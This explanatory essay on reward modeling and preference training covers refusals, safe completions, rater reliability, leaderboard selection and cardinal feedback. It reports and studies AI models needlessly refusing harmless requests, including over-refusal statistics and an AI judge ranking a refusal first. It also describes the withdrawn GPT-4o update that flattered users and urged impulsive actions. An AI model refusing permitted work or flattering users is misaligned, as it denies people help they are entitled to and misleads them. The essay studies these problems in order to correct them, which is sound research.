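The problem is milder if the two kinds of verdict apply to different prompts, because the reward model can then learn to favor answers on one set of prompts and refusals on the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead predict a range of scores for each reply and penalize the reply when the two kinds of verdict conflict.

Another solution is to score helpfulness and harm separately. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, cites Safe RLHF, which limits how much harm the model may cause. Training subtracts the harm score, multiplied by a weight, from the helpfulness score, and raises the weight while harm is over the limit. In the phone example, full instructions have an average helpfulness of 1 and an average harm of 5, so a refusal scores higher once the weight exceeds 0.2. This works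 only if the harm score reflects the size of the harm, and the people who send the requests are badly placed to provide that score.

OpenAI also trained earlier models, including o3, directly on safety, teaching them to consult a written policy while reasoning and then to comply or refuse. Developers can therefore preserve refusals even if ordinary users would vote against almost all of them.

### Models that refuse too much

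A refusal can win a harmlessness comparison even when the request carries almost no risk, because a reply that does nothing is hard to call harmful. Counting wins ignores the stakes here, as it does in helpfulness comparisons, but now the error favors caution. If harmlessness gets too much weight, the model refuses people it should help.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates for six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set of harmless questions that can sound dangerous. They refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless requests. Developers seem to have fixed the familiar cases better than the underlying problem, though prompts written to provoke needless refusals are much harder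 than ordinary requests.

Some needless refusals don't come from preference training. On another hard set of harmless prompts, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. Changing how raters judge the model's replies would not affect the classifier's decisions.

AI judges can make assistants more cautious. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gives an example from training in which a judge was told to prefer helpful replies in borderline cases. The judge still ranked a refusal of a harmless request above two answers that didn't use the files available to the assistant. It ranked a third answer, which did use the files, first. The example illustrates a bias but doesn't show how common it is.

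Developers can also train against needless refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a method that scores replies to harmless prompts by averaging a helpfulness score from an ordinary reward model with a refusal penalty from GPT-5-mini. The method works only if the developer has correctly identified which prompts are harmless, which is hardest for requests like the one about the phone.

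### Safe completions

OpenAI's 2025 alternative, called safe completion, has the model give as much help as it safely can. The older approach depended heavily on how a request sounded. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, o3 fully answered a request for technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward so that it depends on what the reply contains:

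reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply that fully follows the safety policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe violation gets 0, and a minor violation gets something in between. Helpfulness covers useful alternatives and well-explained refusals as well as doing what the user asked. Helpfulness is multiplied by safety, so a reply with a safety score of 0 gets 0 overall, however helpful it is. In the phone example, full instructions might score 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the partial answer 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

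The partial answer also lets the developer be careful about much smaller risks. A refusal does more good than full instructions only if the harm exceeds 100 points, but the partial answer does more good than full instructions once the harm exceeds about 31, because legitimate users still get 70% of the value they wanted.

To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. An AI grader assessed their replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious requests scored more than one point higher than the other version's on a four-point helpfulness scale. The scoring rules partly guaranteed this gap by giving every bare refusal the lowest mark.

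Human judgments are better evidence. Three to five people compared each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They didn't see OpenAI's safety policy.

| Model | Replies rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Test model with refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model with safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers also tended to prefer the safe-completion models when weighing helpfulness against harm. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so comparing the pair of test models gives better evidence about the method itself.

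Safe completions also made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the AI grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

All of these tests compared one cautious model with another. In the phone example, the partial answer beats a refusal for all 99 legitimate users, but it loses every comparison with the full instructions if the people who ask vote. OpenAI's method relies on the safety score to reverse that result.

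## How can you tell an undervalued behavior from one that deserves to lose?

OpenAI uses a safety score to overrule users who would vote for full instructions. A developer who overrules users needs to be right, because many behaviors that lose most of their comparisons are simply bad. Users may dislike hedges because most hedges tell them nothing, and dislike clarifying questions because the answer was obvious. People can also defend almost any losing behavior as undervalued by claiming that it prevents a disaster that hasn't appeared in the samples yet.

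Comparison data can show that a behavior loses, but not whether it should. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven datasets for features that distinguish the two answers in a pair, without choosing the features in advance. They then estimated how each feature changes an answer's win rate, holding length constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
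|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 points |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |

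Refusals do badly in Chatbot Arena, but Anthropic's raters preferred them for violent or illegal requests. The uncertainty feature includes both honest doubt and dodging the question. If answers with that feature lost because they dodged the question, the raters were right to reject them. These results are correlations, so something else about the answers may explain part of each effect.

### Whose judgment counts?

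Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play. They can extend the designer's judgment to cases the designer has no time for, in which case the designer may overrule them. OpenAI took this view in 2022, when its researchers wrote that they were aligning a model to their own preferences and favored applicants for the rating job who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Raters can instead supply evidence about a fact or about what the community thinks. Or they can have authority, like a small legislature, so that their decision counts because they made it, whether or not it is correct.

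Whether a hedge that loses a fair vote deserves to lose depends on the raters' role. If they have the authority to decide which behavior is better, the result stands even when the hedge scores higher on average. If their votes are only evidence about which behavior is better, the result can be mistaken, and better evidence should replace it.

Coyne recommends choosing the role to suit the question. A vote can't settle whether a model's hedges match its errors, because that is a matter of fact. Users know best how much a needless question annoys them. Coyne would give the public authority over whether an assistant should refuse to say who won the 2020 US election, because that decision is a matter of democratic legitimacy, even though the winner is a matter of fact.

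Coyne requires a random or representative group of raters for that authority, and ordinary comparison data rarely comes from one. In the phone example, the people who request the instructions don't represent everyone affected, because the former partner doesn't get to rate the responses.

Overruling users can still be paternalistic, as Coyne warns. A developer can reduce the risk by asking the same people to choose between policies instead of replies. For example, before they know which folder they will want cleared, they could choose between an assistant that always asks and one that guesses and is wrong 30% of the time. If they prefer the one that asks, training it to ask doesn't overrule them. If they choose the one that guesses, knowing its error rate, the claim that asking is undervalued becomes much weaker.

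### Did the raters have a preference?

A developer learns little from a vote if the rater had no real opinion. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues compared pairs of scores that the same person had given to nearly identical material. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the pairs from one public dataset and 36% of those from another. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in another.

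The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater gave the same exchange very different scores. They attributed 25 to raters having no real opinion and 14 to raters forming an opinion on the spot. Most of the rest looked like careless or confused ratings. These figures cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that most ratings reflect no real opinion.

Random votes only pull win rates toward 50%, so they can't turn a winner into a loser. Errors that lean one way can.

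Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of their raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Lower harm scores could put refusals at a disadvantage. But someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may have produced part of the pattern. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could also push many raters in the same direction, though they haven't yet tested this.

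A developer can cheaply check for both problems by showing raters some of the same pairs again a few days later, with the order swapped and the wording slightly changed.

### A test that can come out either way

Suppose an assistant sends email for its user and asks for confirmation before each message. For 98% of messages, the question is unnecessary and loses 0.5 points. For the other 2%, it stops a message from going to the wrong person and gains 50 points. If raters know how each message would have turned out, asking wins only 2% of its comparisons with sending without asking, but it gains 0.02 × 50 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51 points per message on average.

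To tell whether a behavior is undervalued or deserves to lose, a developer must first name the rival behavior. Asking before sending a message is better than sending it at once, but it may not be better than a short delay with an "undo" button. If the delay loses 0.1 points when nothing is wrong and lets users catch four out of five mistakes, it gains 0.02 × 40 − 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.70 points per message, and asking deserves to lose to it.

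The developer then needs to choose what to measure before looking at any results. Here it could be whether the message reached someone it shouldn't have, and how much time the user spent on the question. A rough comparison of the two is often enough. There are 49 needless questions for every useful one, so asking is worthwhile if a misdirected message is more than 49 times as bad as a needless question. Users can judge whether it is without agreeing on an exact number.

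The next step is to split the results by the suspected hidden context. For example, all the mistakes might occur in the 10% of messages that go to someone outside the user's company.

| Messages | Share of all messages | Comparisons that asking wins | Average gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| To colleagues only | 90% | 0% | −0.5 |
| To someone outside | 10% | 20% | +9.6 |
| All messages | 100% | 2% | +0.51 |

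Users who find the question annoying are right about nine messages out of ten. The assistant should ask only about the remaining tenth, the outside messages, which raises the average gain from 0.51 to 0.96 points per message. Asking still loses 80% of comparisons on outside messages, so a developer who looked only at win rates would remove it there too.

Someone who splits the data in enough ways will eventually find a group in which a favorite behavior looks good, so the developer should choose the split in advance or confirm it on new data. The developer must also weight each group by its share of real use. A test made up mostly of outside messages would greatly exaggerate the value of asking about every message.

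### How many cases does the test need?

Estimating the win rate takes far fewer comparisons than estimating the average gain. Asking has an 82% chance of losing ten comparisons out of ten. A sample of 100 messages has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing no mistakes, in which case asking appears to have only downsides. It has a 27% chance of containing exactly one, which puts the average gain at almost exactly zero. But about one sample in 20 contains five or more mistakes, which makes asking look at least four times as valuable as it is.

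The gain varies from message to message with a standard deviation of 50.5 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or about 7.1 points. The standard error of the average is that figure divided by the square root of the sample size, n. For the true average to stand two standard errors above zero, n must satisfy

0.51 = 2 × 7.1 / √n

which gives about 770 messages. Even then, the measured average would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching it, the developer would need about 1,550. If the mistake were ten times rarer and ten times worse, the average gain would hardly change, but the 770 would become about 8,000.

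A developer who has studied past accidents can test a cautious behavior where it is likely to matter, which takes far fewer cases than sampling messages at random. For messages to outsiders, the same formula gives only about 18 cases. That is too few for the formula to be reliable, but a few dozen would probably be enough.

### Changing one feature at a time

Even when a behavior clearly loses, the developer may not know what raters disliked. Fein and colleagues solved this problem for reward models by adding a hedge to otherwise identical answers, but they didn't ask people to judge the same pairs.

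Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected both kinds of verdict for five other features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to add it, then rewrite the results to remove it. They compared these two versions with each other, rather than with the original, so that any traces of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted.

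On average, the choices of four reward models differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of the pairs. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Their choices were closest to people's on list formatting, which people also liked. Three commercial models acting as judges chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

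The jargon result shows why isolating a feature matters. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. But when jargon was the main difference between two answers, people mostly rejected it. The two sets of judgments came from different people, but the most likely explanation is that the answers with jargon in the training data had other merits. Similarly, answers with hedges could lose because of other flaws.

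Vagueness is the feature that most resembles hedging. The human majority preferred specific answers, while the reward models often chose vague ones. The researchers judged those pairs themselves because the questions were technical, so this result is less independent than the others. It is still a warning to anyone defending hedges, because an answer can avoid being wrong by saying very little.

Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the majority human judgment as correct, which is reasonable for padding and jargon but not for undervalued behaviors. A reward model that always agreed with the majority would still score the direct answer higher in the folder case. Developers can use a paired test to identify which feature lost, but they still have to measure outcomes to learn whether it deserved to lose.

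### Repairing a reward model with added pairs

The same technique can produce training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, added it to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the winner. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases adding examples from Chatbot Arena.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people | 95% confidence interval |
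|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 points | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 points | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 points | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 points | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | +4.7 points | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. But only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clear. For flattery and lists, the researchers think the new pairs corrected a bias that the models didn't have.

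Overcorrection is a particular danger for hedges and questions, which are only sometimes appropriate. If every added pair favored the hedge, the reward model would learn to score hedged answers higher everywhere. A developer would need pairs in which the hedged version beats the plain one when the answer is wrong and loses to it when the answer is right. For questions, the pairs could use the same request with and without the detail that makes it clear.

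Movva and colleagues corrected Chatbot Arena data more directly, by reversing the labels where users had preferred harmful content to a refusal. The reward model's safety score rose by 37% with no loss of overall performance. In Coyne's terms, this method treats raters as extending the designer's judgment, so the developer is responsible for choosing which votes to reverse.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

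In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Such a model may be slightly more pleasant in most conversations and much worse in a few. If so, it would win most pairwise comparisons despite being worse on average, and an assistant that holds back from flattery would be undervalued.

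The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, results looked good on the company's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, but some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update.

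OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In a shorter statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

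OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no figures from the A/B test, so we don't know how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. The case also doesn't prove that testers' impressions are generally better than user votes, because testers' false alarms go unreported. OpenAI's more specific mistake was to rely on the A/B test for something it didn't measure. The testers' doubts were a reason to define a harmful outcome and look for it before release.

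Flattery doesn't come only, or even usually, from user votes. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of how readily a model defers to the user. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and measure, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, which mirrored users' opinions 82% of the time after preference training and 93% after a final stage that included rewards checked by a program. A developer who tested only the finished model might have attributed its flattery to the raters' preferences.

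### Choosing a model by its win rate

Fixing the training data isn't enough if the developer then chooses among finished models by win rate. Developers typically have several candidates and may choose which one to release based on its results on a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena's leaderboard ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, so choosing the top scorer selects by pairwise preference again.

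Suppose two candidates are identical, except that one asks a clarifying question on 10% of prompts and loses 70–30 on those. The candidate that asks wins 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 30% = 48% of comparisons overall. On a chess-style rating scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, it would be 14 points behind.

Fourteen points is a small gap for this leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model, submitted twice under different names, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those margins are 95% intervals, then about four times in five, a developer choosing between the two candidates by score would still release the one that asks less. Repeating that choice with every new version could gradually remove the behavior, even if no reward model penalized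 it.

Large developers have been able to test many versions of a model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before choosing one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They also found that developers can train for the leaderboard. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

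The Llama 4 release shows how far a leaderboard entry can differ from the model people get. Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick took second place. The leaderboard's operators later said it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version fell to fifth once the ranking controlled for length and formatting. The public version came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

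Controlling for style doesn't stop clarifying questions from being undervalued, because users also vote against the delay. A more reliable safeguard is to first reject any candidate that fails an outcome test, then compare the win rates of the rest. OpenAI adopted a similar rule after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, committing to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even if the A/B tests look good.

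## Does it help to record how much better one answer is?

An outcome test before release accounts for the stakes only after training is over. Raters could supply some information about the stakes earlier, by recording how much better the winner is when they compare answers. This is called cardinal feedback, while feedback that records only which answer is better is called ordinal.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

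To measure willingness to pay, Whitfill and Slocum asked raters to pick the better of two answers and then enter the most they would happily spend to get it instead of the worse one. Money suits the purpose because amounts can be added, so an improvement worth $5 should count as much as five improvements worth $1. In one pair, a rater valued a real explanation of data structures 6.34 more than a reply that read only "#NAME?". In another, a more formal and informative account of the term "nuclear family" was worth 0.13 more than an adequate one.

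The reward model then learns to match the amounts. If w is what the rater would pay, training minimizes

loss = average of (r_better − r_worse − w)²

In the folder case, users who mean A prefer the direct answer by 3 points, and users who mean B prefer the question by 27. If d is again the direct answer's lead, the loss is 0.7(d − 3)² + 0.3(d + 27)². It is lowest at d = 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 27 = −6, so the question scores 6 points higher, which is the true difference in mean utility. If the question were worth only half a point, the same loss would put the direct answer ahead by 0.5, which is also correct. These two cases can't be told apart from votes alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly prove that fitting numerical ratings of single answers by squared error recovers average utility, whatever the hidden context.

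Whitfill and Slocum also adapt DPO by replacing r in the squared error with DPO's expression for an answer's score, β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). With β = 1, a lead of 6 for the question makes the odds of asking it rather than answering directly about 400 times higher.

Recording the margin helps only if the rater knows the stakes. An outside rater who assumes that everyone means A will give the direct answer 3 points, and the reward model will learn the wrong preference more strongly than it would without the margin.

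### What the experiments found

Five raters supplied more than 25,000 judgments on prompts from Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. They reported that stating how much better one answer was took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better one. These amounts contain information that the choices lack, since a model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% lower squared error than one trained on the choices.

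In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so raters could judge the models as wholes. Whitfill and Slocum checked which model each training method would favor. Across 401 judgments, the method using payments favored a model the rater liked at least as much as the other 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the payment method was right 44 times and DPO 16 times, with both counted as right when the rater was indifferent. The researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the gap may somewhat overstate the payment method's advantage.

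The second experiment used a reward model in place of human raters. Training on the differences between its scores gave 50% higher average reward than training on which answer it chose. But the same kind of model both labeled the data and graded the results, so the recorded preference strengths had none of the noise that people would add.

The third experiment fine-tuned a Mistral 7B model on the human judgments.

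| Measure | DPO | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred answer first | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

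The pattern is what the theory predicts. The model did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style, without getting more pairs right overall. But the evidence is weak, because both models ranked pairs only slightly better than chance and the paper gives no margins of error for these figures. The style percentages could come from as few as nine pairs, with one model ranking six correctly and the other five.

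The results also vary widely with β. At β = 0.01, the weighted rates were 47.2% for DPO and 75.6% with payments, while at β = 0.25 they were 22.8% and 28.2%. Results on the weighted measures were better with payments at every setting, so the direction of the effect looks more reliable than its size.

None of the experiments tested hedges, clarifying questions or refusals. The human raters were judging answers to other people's requests, so they couldn't know what an ambiguous request meant.

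### Noise, personal scales and exaggeration

Random errors in the amounts do little harm. The amounts in the folder case already have a standard deviation of 13.7 points, because users mean different things, so it takes about 21 users to put the average two standard errors from zero. If each user also misjudged the amount by a random 27 points or so, it would take about 100. That is practical if many requests resemble each other, but in the data used for training, only one rater judged each pair. On a small shared set, the raters agreed about 67% of the time.

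Personal scales are harder to average, because one rater's "$5" may be another's "$50". Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. This does no harm if everyone sometimes means A and sometimes means B. But suppose the 30% have more at stake in everything they ask, so all their amounts are nine times as large as everyone else's. Rescaling shrinks their 27 to 3, and the average becomes 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2 in favor of the direct answer. The Pell Grant students could lose their influence in the same way. They might also lose it without rescaling, because the students who most need the grant have the least money to pay for advice about it.

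The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found that stated and real payments were broadly similar, but a rater who pays nothing can name any figure. Suppose 7 users in 1,000, all of whom mean A, claim that the direct answer is worth 1,000 points to them instead of 3. The average moves from −6 to about +1, and the direct answer wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by misreporting ordinary votes, but each false vote counts only once.

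A limit on each amount would help. With a maximum of 10 points, the question would still lead by 0.9, but with any maximum below 7, the direct answer would lead again. A fixed budget, which Whitfill and Slocum suggest for future work, might work better. Raters could still claim that one improvement was enormous, but they would have less left for the others.

### Grades such as "slightly better"

Grades are easier to collect than amounts, and several training methods use them. Suppose users who mean A mark the direct answer "slightly better" and users who mean B mark the question "much better". *HelpSteer2-Preference* scores "slightly better" as 1, "better" as 2 and "much better" as 3, and tests two ways of using this score, m.

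The scaled loss multiplies each pair's usual loss by m, so a "much better" pair counts as if it appeared three times in the data. The direct answer's lead becomes ln(0.7 × 1 / (0.3 × 3)), or −0.25, so the question scores higher.

The margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, instead demands a bigger gap between the scores when the grade is higher:

loss = average of −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

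This increases the direct answer's lead from 0.85 to 1.31, although it might seem that it should help the question. Each vote's loss has a slope of at most 1, and at least 0.5 when the two scores are equal and the margin is zero or more. At equal scores, the 70% of votes for the direct answer therefore contribute at least 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 in its favor, while the 30% for the question contribute at most 0.3, so no margins of zero or more can put the question ahead.

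A third method treats each grade as a probability, for instance 75% for "slightly better" and 95% for the top grade. The direct answer then averages 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 54%, so it keeps a small lead.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that the developer has to invent all these numbers. Their reward model learns cutoffs along with the scores. When one answer's score leads by less than the first cutoff, the most likely label is "slightly better", and when it leads by more than the last cutoff, it is "much better". A "slightly better" vote is then evidence that the preferred answer should score higher, but not by much.

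Users can also rate each answer separately instead of comparing them. On the scale NVIDIA used, 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. If users who mean A give the direct answer a 4, users who mean B give it a 0, and everyone gives the question a 3, the direct answer averages 2.8, which is 0.2 lower than the question.

The table shows the direct answer's lead under each method. In the last column, the question is worth only half a point, all users mark their choice "much better", and those who rate the question give it a 2. The learned cutoffs are assumed to be 1 and 2.

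| Method | Question worth 7 | Question worth ½ |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | −6 | +0.5 |
| Votes only | +0.85 | +0.85 |
| Payments | −6 | +0.5 |
| Scaled loss | −0.25 | +0.85 |
| Margin loss | +1.31 | +3.29 |
| Grades as probabilities | +0.16 | +0.75 |
| Learned cutoffs | −0.30 | +2.31 |
| Ratings from 0 to 4 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Three of the methods that use grades or ratings get both cases right, but only narrowly. If users who mean B had marked the question "better" instead of "much better", the scaled loss would have favored the direct answer. Learned cutoffs at 3 and 6 would also have put the direct answer slightly ahead.

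Grades can't measure how much better an answer is because only their order has a fixed meaning. "Much better" isn't defined as three times as good as "slightly better", and the top grade covers both a loss of 27 points and a loss of 2,700. When the top grade counts three times as much as the bottom one, a minority of less than 25% can never win under the scaled loss. The assistant that confirms each email prevents a mistake in only 2% of cases, so asking would lose badly even though each mistake does 100 times as much harm as a needless question.

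The cutoffs that Afsharrad and colleagues learn don't solve this, because they reflect how raters use the grades and how consistent the raters are. Fitting the grades better is still useful. On 448 held-out pairs, their main method predicted the grade to within one level 72.5% of the time, versus 48.7% for the best older method with cutoffs added afterwards. It also had the highest average in 7 of 12 comparisons on two general tests of reward models. They report that its errors were 87% smaller than those of a standard reward model, but that figure is hard to interpret because the two models' scores may not be on the same scale.

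NVIDIA's results agree with the algebra above. On one of those general tests, the margin loss did no better than ignoring the grades (both 91.5%), while the scaled loss reached 92.7%. A model trained first on helpfulness ratings and then on comparisons with the scaled loss reached 93.7%, so the two kinds of data seem to complement each other. Raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. But the general tests don't weight pairs by how much is at stake, so they can't show whether a reward model handles large stakes well. In DPO, the scaled loss barely changed the win rate on Arena-Hard (52.9% compared with 52.8%).

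### How cleaning the data can remove the minority

Three to five people judged most pairs in NVIDIA's dataset. The developers kept the three most similar grades, averaged them, and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart or averaged close to zero. Agreement between raters rose from 0.489 to 0.878, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

This makes sense if outlying grades are mistakes. Suppose five users judge the folder replies, and three mark the direct answer "slightly better" while two mark the question "much better". The average of all five grades favors the question by 0.6. But the three most similar grades favor the direct answer, so the dataset records it as slightly better and leaves out the grades from the two users who would have lost their files. With only three users, split two to one, the developers would drop the pair.

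*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, treated the top two as the same, and discarded comparisons with the lower two. In the folder case, this would remove all the mild votes for the direct answer, so the question would win every remaining comparison. But the question would still win them all if only 1% of users meant B, even though asking everyone would then do more harm than good.

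Liu and colleagues propose that raters mark an answer "slightly better" when they think 75% of people would prefer it. This gives the grade a definite meaning, and the finer labels made reward models more accurate in their experiments. But it asks raters to estimate the win rate. If they all did this perfectly in the folder case, their estimates would be 70%, which developers could already calculate from the votes. Developers who want to know the stakes should avoid this wording.

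### Comparing answers to different prompts

Raters could also compare answers to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the Bradley-Terry model allows this. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, raters label such pairs more accurately, because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In their experiments, reward models trained on these pairs picked better answers, especially when the answers to each prompt were very similar. However, the experiments used other reward models instead of human raters, and people may find it much harder to compare a recipe with a legal explanation.

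These comparisons are still ordinal, but including answers to other prompts can provide some information about the stakes, as the two vague replies did. The direct answer may rank far below the question for users who mean B and only a few places above it for users who mean A.

Whether this is enough depends on the other answers. Under the Borda count, the question wins only if fewer than 30% of them fall between 7 and 10 points, assuming the rest fall between −20 and 7. If most answers in the dataset are good, they fall in the higher range and the direct answer wins. A developer could avoid this by including plenty of bad answers, or by asking raters which of two improvements, on two different prompts, they would rather have. The raters' choices would give direct evidence about trade-offs between prompts, which ordinary comparisons don't provide.

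### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues take another approach, which needs only ordinary votes. Their distributional reward models predict a range of possible scores for each answer. One version predicts the mean μ and standard deviation of a bell curve. The chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 is then

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. In both, the spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, so it doesn't vanish with more data.

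With only the two folder replies, this model could fit the 70–30 split by assigning a wide spread to either one. It needs comparisons with other answers to tell which. If the question beats two vague replies every time and the direct answer beats them 70% of the time, the data suggest that the direct answer is the divisive one.

A risk-averse developer can then score each answer by the low end of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile of the predicted scores. They tested this on Anthropic's mixed helpfulness and harmlessness verdicts, without telling the model which kind each verdict was.

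| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak prompt | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed scores, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Bell curve, average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |

Predicting a spread didn't help by itself, and both versions did worse than the ordinary model when scored by their averages. The gain came from using the low end of the spread. This lowered helpfulness accuracy by about two points compared with the ordinary model, whereas training on the harmlessness verdicts alone lowered it to chance level. The researchers didn't train an assistant with these scores, so the effect on actual replies is unknown.

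### When risk aversion goes wrong

If the model has learned the true range of outcomes in the folder case, the low end is −20 for the direct answer and 7 for the question, so risk aversion favors asking. But it also favors asking when the question is worth only half a point, even though the direct answer is then better on average. Risk aversion gives the most weight to the worst outcomes without measuring the stakes, so it suits undervalued behaviors only when those outcomes do matter most.

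It can also rank a useful but divisive answer too low. Suppose frank criticism of a novel is worth 20 points to 95% of writers and −1 to the rest, while empty praise is worth 0 to everyone. The criticism is far better on average, but the praise ranks higher because its low end is 0 and the criticism's is −1.

Risk aversion can correct a model's overconfidence, but too much of it makes the model hedge too much. If a model is right 70% of the time, saying "certain" has a worst-case Brier penalty of 1, while saying "70% sure" has one of 0.49. Saying "50% sure" has the best worst case, because the penalty is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong, but its average penalty is higher than the 0.21 for "70% sure". A developer who cared only about the worst case would therefore train the model to sound equally doubtful about everything.

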